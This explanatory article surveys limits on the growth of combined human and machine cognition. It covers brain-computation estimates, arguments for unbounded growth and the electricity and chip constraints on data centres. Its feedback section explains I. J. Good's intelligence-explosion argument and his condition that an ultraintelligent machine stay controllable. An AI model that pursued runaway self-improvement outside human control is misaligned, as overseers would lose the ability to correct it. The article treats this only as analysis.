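# Limits on the growth of combined human and machine cognition

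## What total cognitive activity is and how to count it

Combined human and machine cognition is all the information processing that people and computers do. It includes a chemist reading a journal, a phone turning speech into text, and a language model drafting a contract that a lawyer then corrects. The total grows every year, slowly for people and very fast for chips and software. Some writers hold that this growth has no limit. Others argue that electricity, physics, or the need for somebody to read what the machines produce limits it.

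Part of the disagreement is over what is growing. Total cognitive activity is all the information processing that people and machines do in a period, whether or not it produces anything useful. Usable output is the part of that activity that produces correct results people can rely on. Total activity can grow without limit while usable output stands still. For example, a company can put the same question to ten times as many copies of a model and learn nothing more. But usable output can't exceed total activity, at least when both are measured in the same unit, because it is part of that activity. A limit on total activity therefore also limits usable output, but proof that total activity keeps growing doesn't establish whether usable output will grow too.

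### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, frame hypotheses and evaluate results, while computers did the routine work in between. Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, treated a trained person and their tools, language and methods as a single system. He also made an early, open-ended prediction that improvements would continue until every contributing discipline had stopped advancing. He wanted to improve comprehension and problem solving, so his prediction was about something close to usable output.

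Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, gave the philosophical argument for treating person and tool as one system. They argued that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it also counts as thinking outside it. They also claimed that a notebook can hold the beliefs of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who consults it constantly and trusts it automatically. The philosopher Brie Gertler calls the claim about beliefs the more contentious half of the argument, and a count of cognitive activity does not need it. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies the idea to present-day systems. The comparison with Otto is awkward there, because a person who must check a machine's report before using it does not trust it automatically.

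### Four units

Thinking has no agreed unit. In *The computational power of a human society*, Wolpert and Harper (2024) model whole societies as computers but concede that nobody yet has a clear idea how best to model computation in such systems. Four rough units are still available.

Operations per second is the easiest to apply to machines. The usual operation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a single-author preprint, builds a total for a civilisation from three quantities:

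operations per second = power × share of power that goes to cognition × operations per joule

That total measures capacity, which Sharma warns is "not realised cognitive throughput". A chip that repeats one pointless calculation all day counts as much as a chip that helps to design a drug. The count also leaves out memory and the movement of data. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed about 10,000 terabytes to store its connection strengths. Izhikevich did not have that much storage, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

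Human-equivalent hours are the hours a competent person would need to do the same work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, uses a headcount instead, measuring AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make an equal contribution. The paper estimates that this "population" of AI researchers could grow about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 2.5 coming from more hardware and a factor of ten from getting the same work out of less computation. A count of operations would miss most of that growth because it leaves out the gains in efficiency.

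A count in human-equivalent hours depends on which human the machine is compared with. The same paper notes that in some fields an exceptional researcher can be hundreds of times more productive than a peer. The count also treats all working time alike, though only part of it is spent thinking. In 1957 Licklider logged his own working time and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours on calculations to put six experiments on speech into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. A machine that takes over the calculation saves hours but may add no insight.

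Counting independent contributions means counting each distinct finding or line of evidence once, however many thinkers repeat it. If fifty agents read the same mistaken article and report the same mistake, they have made one contribution. Statisticians can express the overlap as an effective team size, the number of independent thinkers who would supply as much evidence as a given group of correlated ones. Wolpert and Harper use a loosely similar measure for societies. They take the variety of occupations as a proxy for social computation, so another thousand clerks of an existing kind would not raise the total. Counting independent contributions does not measure correctness, since ten unrelated errors count as ten contributions. It also requires someone to judge when two findings are the same, and a strict judge will undervalue a repeated experiment, which adds little new but may be the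 reason anyone believes the original.

Checked results are results that somebody has examined to a stated standard and accepted. This unit comes closest to usable output, and Licklider had something like it in mind when he left evaluation to people. But the count leaves out correct results that nobody has examined and includes errors that the checker missed. It also gives a corrected invoice the same weight as a proof of an old conjecture.

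### The human baseline

A comparison with machines starts from a population of about 8.1 billion, the figure Sharma uses, and a power draw of roughly 20 watts per brain. Together, human brains draw about 160 gigawatts, around three and a half times the average draw of the world's data centres in 2024. The amount of computation they do is harder to estimate.

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and tried four methods of estimating the computing power needed to match the brain. He gave a shorter account in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). The method he trusts most counts signals. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and he assumes each cell fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses every second. If modelling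 the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He argues that the same range plausibly covers the processes that determine when each cell fires and the changes that make up learning.

He judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10 per cent. Even the narrower range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, spans a factor of 10,000. For all 8 billion people, the middle figure gives a total of about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, with a range from 8 × 10²² to 8 × 10²⁶.

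Estimates of the brain's computation vary so widely mostly because nobody knows which details of a nerve cell matter. A model that treats each signal as one multiplication needs relatively little computation, while one detailed neural-network model of a single neuron could imply about 10²¹ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Experiments cannot yet settle the question, because researchers have no reliable way to record everything that enters and leaves a neuron in a living animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Better instruments might not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, an old microprocessor they could observe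 and manipulate in full, and the methods failed to give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

Carlsmith's other methods do not narrow the estimate much. Scaling up from image-recognition networks gave him 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, using two inputs he calls "very made-up". Scaling up from network models of the retina gave 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

Expressing brain activity in FLOP also poses a difficulty that no measurement would remove. Carlsmith compares the task to asking how many bricks a steel bridge equals. One can work out a number of bricks that would surely be enough for a bridge across the same river, but this doesn't give the smallest number that would do, or mean that the steel bridge contains bricks. His figures are likewise estimates of what would be enough. Saying that humanity performs 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second is therefore a loose way of saying that roughly this much computation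 would suffice to replace all human brains, if anyone had the software.

Uncertainty about the brain's computing power carries over into any comparison with machines. Sharma estimates that the world's data centres could supply between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP per second of AI-type computation in 2024. That is probably too high, since it applies the energy efficiency of 2026 hardware to the machines of 2024. Dividing the low estimate by 10¹⁷ FLOP per second per brain and the high estimate by 10¹³, the ends of Carlsmith's range, gives between about 18,000 and 1.1 billion brains, or between two millionths and about a seventh of humanity. Sharma uses a narrower range for the brain, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and gives 100,000 to 10 million brain-equivalents, although the preprint's own inputs put the low end nearer 20,000. Any predicted year for machines to overtake humans in total operations therefore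 depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used.

### Ceilings, rate limits and conversion losses

People use the word "limit" for at least three different things. A ceiling is a level that a quantity can never pass, such as the 300 cars that fit in a car park with 300 spaces. A rate limit caps how fast something can happen, but not necessarily the total. A toll booth that handles six cars a minute can handle any number of cars if it stays open long enough. A conversion loss is the share of added activity that does not become usable output. If a baker who sells all 100 of her loaves starts baking 200 and sells 130, she wastes 70 of the extra 100, a conversion loss of 70 per cent.

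With a steady conversion loss of 70 per cent, usable output still grows, at 30 per cent of the pace it would have had without the loss. It stops growing only if the loss on each new addition reaches 100 per cent. Under a fixed rate limit, the running total keeps growing, but the amount added each year stays the same. Someone who says that the stock of checked knowledge will grow without end and someone who says that its growth has stalled may therefore be describing the same limit.

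### One analyst and 100 agents

Different units can give very different measures of the same cognitive activity. In a hypothetical case, an analyst at an investment firm runs 100 AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that work through a task on their own. They write 400 reports a day, and she can check 20. Each report takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and would take a competent person five hours to write. Because the agents share one model and one set of sources, the 400 reports contain only 40 distinct findings. Of the 20 reports she checks, 15 pass. The firm then doubles the number of agents without changing the model or sources, and this produces four more distinct findings.

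| Unit, per day | 100 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Human-equivalent hours | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Independent contributions | 40 | 44 |
| Checked results | 20 examined, 15 accepted | 20 examined, 15 accepted |

The 100 agents average about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At Carlsmith's middle figure, that is roughly one brain working day and night. Across his range, it is anywhere from less than a hundredth of a brain to more than 90 brains. The same agents work as many hours as 250 people on eight-hour days. Her firm could truthfully tell its investors that it has added a staff of 250, and the analyst could truthfully say that she gets 15 reports a day she would put her name to. If several of those reports repeat one finding, she learns less than she would from 15 distinct reports.

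Doubling the agents doubles the operations and the hours and raises independent contributions by a tenth, but it does not change the number of checked results, so the conversion loss on the added activity is 100 per cent. Her checking is a rate limit rather than a ceiling, since she will check 5,000 reports over 250 working days and another 5,000 next year.

If she picked her 20 at random and three in four passed, then about 285 of the 380 reports she left unread on the first day would probably pass too, but she cannot tell which ones. A three-in-four chance may be good enough for a first screen of companies to look into, and then she could use the whole pile. For a figure in a court filing, she would have to open the report and check.

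## Arguments that combined cognition can grow without limit

The firm with 200 agents can expand to 400 and then 800, and its count of operations will double each time. A single firm's figures aren't enough to establish whether that could continue forever, or whether anything useful would grow along with it. Four arguments offer further premises, drawn from the work of two philosophers writing about AI, a statistician, a handful of economists and a physicist. Hardly any of them were trying to show that the total thinking of people and machines has no limit, so their conclusions often stop short of that claim.

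### Composition

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the simplest of the four arguments in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, and will keep up something like that pace until it matches human effort and beyond.
3. Machine effort can stand in for human effort, so the two add together.

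Conclusion: once the two are of similar size, total research effort grows at close to the machine rate.

At these rates, total research grows slowly until shortly before it surges. If machines do a thousandth of all research at the start of a year, the total rises by about 6 per cent over that year, hardly more than people would manage alone. If they do a hundredth, it rises by 28 per cent, and if they do half, it rises 13-fold. The machines' share grows from a thousandth to a half in a little over two years.

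MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on yearly increases of 2,400 per cent for AI and 4 per cent for humans. Comparing doubling times instead gives a ratio of only about 80, because AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years.

The 2.5 for hardware, one of the two factors behind the 25, is a very rough estimate and covers only the computation available for running models, not for training them. The other factor, ten for efficiency, rests mainly on prices. In late 2022 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. By early 2025 a faster model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04. The price fell 500-fold in under three years, or about tenfold a year.

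Trends in training point to a similar figure. The computation used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these trends increase effective compute (physical computation multiplied by gains in software efficiency) more than tenfold a year. Doubling the effective compute used in training roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability.

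All of these numbers are uncertain. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for the growth of training computation between 2022 and 2024. With the other inputs unchanged, the 25-fold figure becomes about 11-fold at the low end of that interval and almost 90-fold at the high end. The conclusion holds at both ends, because a quantity that grows 11-fold a year soon far exceeds one that grows 4 per cent a year.

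The third premise is weaker. The price of reaching a fixed exam score has fallen, but the price of research may not have fallen as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that even demanding benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with quick feedback, while researchers have to choose what to work on and often wait days for an experiment. Copies of one model also tend to repeat each other, as when the analyst's agents wrote 400 reports containing only 40 distinct findings.

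The two authors don't claim that growth is endless. They expect the largest training runs to grow by another factor of about 10,000 before power and other constraints stop them, probably within a decade, and they list chip production, scarce data and delays inside the hardware as later obstacles. In their moderate scenario, AI research effort grows by a factor of 10¹¹ over ten years. In their conservative scenario, training runs have already stopped growing by the time machines match people, and research effort then grows about fivefold a year, or by a factor of 10⁷ over the following decade. Both figures cover only ten years, and no one expects growth to continue at those rates.

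They also concede that more effort won't yield proportionally more technology. Discoveries get harder as a field matures, researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and drug trials and laboratory equipment don't speed up when more thinking is available. They estimate that achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would take roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort given the first two problems, and they raise this to ten thousandfold to allow for experiments and equipment. They argue that progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could keep the average rate high enough even if medicine stood still. They don't offer a similar argument for how slow human decisions could be offset. To convey a tenfold acceleration, they imagine the twentieth century's technology arriving on schedule while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes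 a day.

### Feedback

In the feedback argument, the machines are responsible for their own growth rate, which the composition argument attributes to outside investment and engineering. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the feedback argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), roughly as follows.

1. People could build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
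2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

Conclusion: there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good guessed, without measurements, that the step past human level would be cheap. He called it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human intellect could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. His estimate three years earlier was even lower. Good (1962) wrote that going from the latent intelligence of a small lizard to that of a human baby would multiply the expense many times, but that a small percentage more would reach "the baby Newton and better".

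Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote him without this condition, as Yudkowsky does at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good expected that, until such a machine existed, the best intellectual work would come from people and computers in very close partnership.

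Nothing in the three premises fixes how much better each new machine is. Suppose the first redesign brings a 10 per cent improvement, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better successor, exactly as Good requires, and the whole series never gets more than about 21 per cent beyond its starting point. Yudkowsky accordingly treats the explosion as a question about the returns on reinvested cognition. Economists have an equation for that sort of question:

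dA/dt = k · S^λ · A^φ

A is the level of the technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. S is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and if it is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects new progress. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and if it is negative, later discoveries are harder because the easy ones have already been made.

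When people do the research, S grows slowly whatever happens to A. But suppose programs do it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then lets twice as many programs run, so S grows in proportion to A. Replacing S with c·A, where c is a constant, gives

dA/dt = K · A^(λ+φ), with K = k · c^λ

The time A takes to double is then proportional to A^(1−λ−φ), which means that each doubling lasts 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before. If the sum of the exponents is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and A grows exponentially, as A₀·e^(Kt), where A₀ is the starting level. If the sum is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and A becomes infinite at time

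T = 1 / [(λ+φ−1) · K · A₀^(λ+φ−1)]

If the sum is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With a first doubling that lasts one year, the cases look like this:

| λ+φ | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 years | 75 years | Growth goes on, ever more slowly |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | Growth goes on at the same rate |
| 1.5 | 16 days | 3.3 years | Infinite after 3.4 years |
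| 2 | 17 hours | 2.0 years | Infinite after 2 years |

In the top row, too, A grows without limit, roughly with the square of the elapsed time. A sum below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but not unlimited growth. A can reach a ceiling only if something outside the equation limits it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the same threshold in words: for rapid and sustained progress, a doubling of inputs must yield at least a doubling of outputs, many times over. If effort grows steadily and φ is below 1, each doubling of S eventually brings λ/(1−φ) doublings of A, and that ratio exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. MacAskill and Moorhouse think past gains in software suggest that the condition holds, and they give roughly even odds that automated research would set off accelerating progress. The threshold depends on how S grows with A. If S grows only with the square root of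 A, perhaps because people still do some indispensable part of the work, λ/2 + φ must exceed 1.

A similar rule applies to models of the whole economy. In a model by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, growth can become explosive even if the exponent on the inputs an economy can accumulate is as low as 0.68, because spillovers from new ideas add another 0.32, bringing the total to 1. A critic published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, calls the assumptions behind this result "mammoth". One of them is that more research spending can always make up for falling research productivity.

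An equation that gives an infinite value no longer describes anything real. In the bottom row of the table, the thirtieth doubling would take about six hundredths of a second, and no laboratory could test or even install a new program in that time. Something the equation leaves out, such as the time an experiment takes or the number of chips available, would limit growth long before then. The date when the equation reaches infinity is also very sensitive to the exponents. If they sum to 1.1, it moves from two years away to about 15, and researchers can't measure the exponents that precisely.

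In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this type to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The equation fitted the past estimates well, but the population growth rate peaked later that decade and has fallen since. A planner can still infer from an exponent sum above 1 that each doubling will come sooner than the last while present conditions hold, but not how long they will hold.

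### Ideas

Good's machine needs hardware to run on. He suggested that a machine that would not design its own replacement could still improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". Several economists have argued that ideas are not subject to this sort of physical constraint, and their work combines into one argument.

1. Any number of people can use an idea at once, and it outlives the person who had it, so ideas accumulate.
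2. The more ideas there are, the more new ones each researcher produces, in proportion.
3. Old ideas combine into new ones, so the supply of candidates doesn't run out.
4. When a material resource becomes scarce, people find more of it or a substitute.

Conclusion: the stock of useful ideas can grow forever, even if the number of researchers doesn't.

The first two premises come from *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990). Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a parking space. Designs are nonrival. Romer's example is a firm that makes 20-megabyte disk drives. It can double its output by building a second identical factory and hiring a second workforce, without redesigning the drive. If it also doubles the engineering hours and gets a 30-megabyte drive, the total storage it produces triples.

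Romer contrasts designs with skills. Somebody who can add can't be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A skill is also lost when its owner dies, so skills per person can't accumulate without bound, while designs can. A trained AI model blurs this distinction because it is a skill that people can copy like a design. But each running copy still needs its own chip capacity and electricity, so its thinking is rival even though the model itself is nonrival.

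Romer's equation for the growth of ideas is

dA/dt = δ · H · A

where A is the number of designs, H the amount of trained human ability devoted to research, and δ (delta) a productivity constant. This is the equation from the feedback argument with both exponents set to 1 and research effort held fixed. The number of designs then grows exponentially at the rate δ·H, with no increase in researchers at all.

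That result depends on the second premise, and Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". If the productivity of researchers rose more slowly than the stock of ideas, growth would slow. He wrote that whether research opportunities are petering out is an empirical question that this sort of theory can't resolve, though in 1990 he saw no sign of it in recent history. Economists have since measured the returns to research in several fields, and their results count against the assumption.

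Over a long enough period, the second premise also requires engineers to become far more productive. At 2 per cent annual growth, an engineer who produces one design a year today would have a successor in a thousand years who produces about 13 every second. No person could read designs that fast, let alone create them, so the successor would have to be mostly machine. Romer wasn't writing about the distant future, and he said that assumptions about it made little difference to the question he cared about, but they matter to a claim that growth has no limit.

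The model also makes ideas easier to count and use than they really are. It treats every new design as distinct and assumes that none makes an old one obsolete, which Romer acknowledges is unrealistic. It also assumes that every researcher has free access to the whole stock of ideas. Easy copying makes ideas more accessible, but an engineer who learns from a rival's patent still has to spend time reading it.

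Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, gave a reason to expect an endless supply of candidate ideas. He modelled new ideas as crosses between old ones, much as a plant-breeding station crosses existing varieties, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of ideas. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* supposes that one pair in a hundred turns out useful. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untried pairs, which yield 61 more, for a total of 210. So far this looks like ordinary exponential growth, but the next totals are 319, 607, 1,939 and nearly 19,000.

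But someone has to try the pairs, and the last of those steps involves about 1.7 million trials. If the researchers can handle only 6,000 trials a period, they add about 60 ideas a period no matter how many pairs are waiting, so the number of ideas grows linearly instead of explosively. Weitzman, whose paper makes one of the best arguments for an unlimited supply of ideas, reached a similar conclusion. He located the ultimate limits to growth less in having new ideas than in "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

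Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, found a further constraint that applies even when trials require no resources. If each combination of ingredients is a random draw and very good ones are exponentially rare, the best result among N draws improves only with the logarithm of N. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, so the quality of the best one rises only in proportion to the number of ingredients. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand combinations and 20 allow about a million, yet the best recipe from 20 is only about twice as good as the best from ten.

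The fourth premise comes from the economist Julian Simon, who held that people's skill and imagination are the one resource that ultimately matters. In the title of one chapter of *The Ultimate Resource II*, he asks whether the supply of natural resources, "Especially Energy", can really be infinite, and answers "Yes!" In the next chapter, *The Grand Theory*, he writes that there is "no practical limit to improving our lot forever", because people's growing ability to create resources has more than made up for local shortages. He refused to accept even a very distant limit, explaining in a Cato Institute piece that if he admitted to seven billion years of remaining energy, somebody would start calculating backwards to next year.

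Simon was describing what resources do for people and what they cost. Copper can get cheaper for centuries while the number of copper atoms stays the same, because miners find new deposits and manufacturers switch to glass fibre. That is a fair reply to people who predict shortages from the size of known reserves, but it is less useful for working out how much computation is possible, because each operation takes some energy. His reasoning also becomes circular when the question is whether energy will limit thought, because it assumes that thoughts are unlimited. In a passage that the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2018) reprinted, Simon calls the resource system "as unlimited as the number of thoughts a person might have".

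In a 1994 essay reprinted in *More People, Greater Wealth, More Resources, Healthier Environment* (Bradley, 2014), Simon also describes a human limit. He says that a shortage of trained workers largely holds progress back, and he welcomes population growth for that reason. Kremer (1993) connects this to the nonrival nature of ideas, which everyone can use once they exist. Even if each person is no more inventive in a larger population, more people produce more inventions in total. The same logic is discouraging when populations stop growing. *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (Kenny, 2023) expects fewer potential innovators and notes that innovation per researcher already seems to be falling. Machines that do research could fill the gap, but Simon's optimism would then have to rest on machines instead of people, and machines need electricity, which he chose not to count.

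### Explanation

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people could come to understand anything, though he says little about growth rates.

1. Any physical change that the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable by someone with the right knowledge.
2. People create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and each solution brings new problems into view.
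3. People are universal explainers: they can understand anything that anyone or anything could understand.

Conclusion: the growth of knowledge need never end, and people will always be near the start of it.

Deutsch considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. The Greek myth of Persephone explains winter by a goddess's yearly trip to the underworld, but a different goddess or a different bargain would explain it equally well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be altered that way, and it also predicts that the southern hemisphere has its summer during the northern winter. Deutsch says that such explanations have reach, meaning that they solve problems their inventors never considered.

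The third premise comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time. Deutsch takes thinking to be a kind of computation, so he concludes that two thinkers differ in what they can grasp only because of their knowledge, memory and speed. People can acquire knowledge, and they can extend their memory and speed with paper and computers. He therefore rejects the idea of a superhuman mind that people couldn't follow in principle. In his view, such a mind would think faster and hold more in memory, and people could add machinery to keep up. He also counts any AI that could create explanations as a person.

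Others had doubted that human understanding reaches so far. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suspected that the universe is stranger than people can suppose, and Richard Dawkins has argued that evolution shaped brains to deal with medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds. Deutsch answers both in the book. He argues that if a region of reality beyond explanation could affect the region people understand, their explanations of the familiar region would be unreliable too. In his view, believing in such a boundary is no better than believing in the supernatural. His argument works against a sharp limit on human understanding, but less well against the possibility that some explanations are just very long.

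The astronomer Martin Rees took up that possibility in an essay for *Aeon* in 2017. He accepted that any process can in principle be computed but denied that computing something means comprehending it. A few lines of code generate the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate fractal, but nobody who has read only the code can picture the result as they would picture a circle. Deutsch had already agreed in his book that a correct calculation can leave its user without an explanation. He holds, however, that a universal computer can also understand, given a program that nobody has yet written for machines. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Rees was worried about unaided brains and Deutsch allows brains any aid.

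The writer Sam Harris raised a related objection in a conversation with Deutsch, which Harris later printed in *Making Sense* (2020). He suggested that there might be truths as far beyond people as human concerns are beyond other animals. Deutsch again answered that universality leaves only memory, speed and knowledge as possible obstacles, and that people can improve all three.

He may be right, but "given enough memory and time" can require far more time than a person has. The analyst in the earlier example could do by hand the 2 × 10¹⁷ operations behind a single agent's report, but at one operation a second she would need about six billion years. Universality guarantees that she could finish in principle, but it doesn't affect how many reports she can complete in a week.

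### Unbounded knowledge at a bounded rate

Knowledge can grow without limit even while thinking slows down. Suppose a civilisation makes its first discovery after one year, its second after two more years, its third after another four, and the wait keeps doubling. The total number of discoveries has no upper limit, but the first 40 would take about a trillion years.

Towards the end of his book, Deutsch considers whether a distant civilisation could keep computing forever by using the energy that seems to be driving the expansion of the universe. It would have to gather that energy over greater and greater distances, so its computations would run more and more slowly, though the number of steps could still be unlimited. Inhabitants who were themselves programs would not notice the slowdown, because their thoughts would slow too, but a person waiting for a cure would.

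Processing can also speed up without adding to knowledge, as it would if more and more chips repeated a pointless calculation. Together, Good's argument about the rate of growth and Deutsch's argument about how far knowledge can eventually go don't prove that useful knowledge will grow ever faster. A proof would also need a premise about how much of the extra thinking produces results people can use.

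Energy gets little attention in these arguments. In Romer's model, research uses only knowledge and trained people, not equipment or power. *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth* (Naudé, 2026) calls the failure to address energy "a glaring gap" in work on innovation and growth. The arguments also rest on different assumptions about people, coordination and checking.

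| Argument | Energy | Human input | Coordination | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Enough for about 10,000 times more training computation | Little needed in research once machines match people | Machine and human effort add together, with some loss in parallel work | Cheaper performance on tests means more real research |
| Feedback | Enough to run each new generation | Someone keeps the machines under control | Losses small enough to keep λ+φ above 1 | Each redesign really is an improvement |
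| Ideas | Left out by Romer; always replaceable for Simon | A fixed supply of researchers for Romer; a growing one for Simon | Every researcher can draw on every idea | Designs work in Romer's model; processing is the limit in Weitzman's |
| Explanation | Enough to continue, perhaps ever more slowly | People, including any AI that can explain | A culture that tolerates criticism | Criticism finds errors sooner or later |

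## Electricity, chips and data movement over the next decade

Companies that run AI systems pay for electricity with every operation, though Romer left it out of his model and Simon chose not to count it. These companies also need chips to do the operations, and memory and cables fast enough to keep those chips supplied with data.

### From electricity to finished tasks

A data centre turns electricity into finished tasks through a chain of factors that multiply together:

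tasks per second = P × s × u × e ÷ c

P is the power supplied, in watts (joules per second), and s is the share of it that reaches the AI chips. A chip running at top speed performs e operations per joule, and u is the fraction of that top speed it achieves in practice. c is the number of operations in one task.

Less than half the power reaches the chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the rest of the server multiplies a chip's power needs by 1.53. Network switches and similar equipment multiply the result by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4. The combined factor is 2.44, so the share of power that reaches the chips, s, is about 41 per cent.

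Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3.1 405B gives a value for u. The run used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, according to *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI. At their top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, the chips would have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. They performed 4 × 10²⁵, so u was about 40 per cent. An H100 draws 700 watts, which makes e about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

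With those values, a one-gigawatt site performs about 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That is enough for more than 1,100 of the analyst's reports per second, or about 100 million a day, compared with the 20 a day she can check.

| Factor | Recent value | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| P, power supplied | About 55 GW on average for all data centres in 2025 | Up 17% in 2025, and up 50% at AI-focused sites |
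| s, share reaching the chips | About 41% at an AI site | Can rise 2.4-fold at most |
| u, share of top speed achieved | About 40% in one large training run | Can rise 2.5-fold at most |
| e, operations per joule | 1.4 × 10¹² for an H100 | Up about 40% a year for leading AI chips |
| c, operations per task | About 10¹⁴ for a chatbot reply | Falls for a fixed task, but people keep choosing bigger tasks |

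Raising s and u to their maximum of 100 per cent would bring a one-time sixfold gain. Any further growth has to come from more power, more efficient chips or tasks that need less computation. The Landauer limit sets a physical minimum for the energy of an operation, but today's chips use far more.

### How much power there is

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026) that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030. The 2025 figure is 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

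AI accounts for a growing share of data centres' electricity use. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030. That is about 25 per cent a year, half the 2025 rate. A year earlier, in *Energy demand from AI*, the IEA had projected growth of 30 per cent a year for a slightly different series, the electricity used by servers with AI chips. Growth is certain to slow eventually, because if electricity use at all data centres rose by 50 per cent a year, within ten years it would match the entire world's use in 2025.

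Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) expect higher consumption than the IEA does. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, they use shipments of servers and chips to estimate that data centers in the United States consumed 192 TWh in 2024 and will consume 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. This central estimate is hard to reconcile with the IEA's world total, which would leave about 300 TWh for all other countries together in 2030, when they already used roughly 220 TWh in 2024. Smith and colleagues attribute a similar gap with the IEA's 2025 forecast to different assumptions about how many servers and chips manufacturers will ship.

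The result also depends on how heavily the servers are used. In the central case, servers that run finished models operate at 20 per cent of capacity in 2030 and draw 20 per cent of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30 per cent adds 133 TWh with the same number of servers.

The same uncertainty affects figures in gigawatts, which usually describe what equipment could draw. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overheads, if they all ran at full power at once. That is roughly the peak demand of New York State. Running that way all year, they would use about 263 TWh, more than half the IEA's total for data centres of every kind. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, projected only 5 GW by the end of 2025, but its figure was for actual consumption by generative AI alone, excluding cooling.

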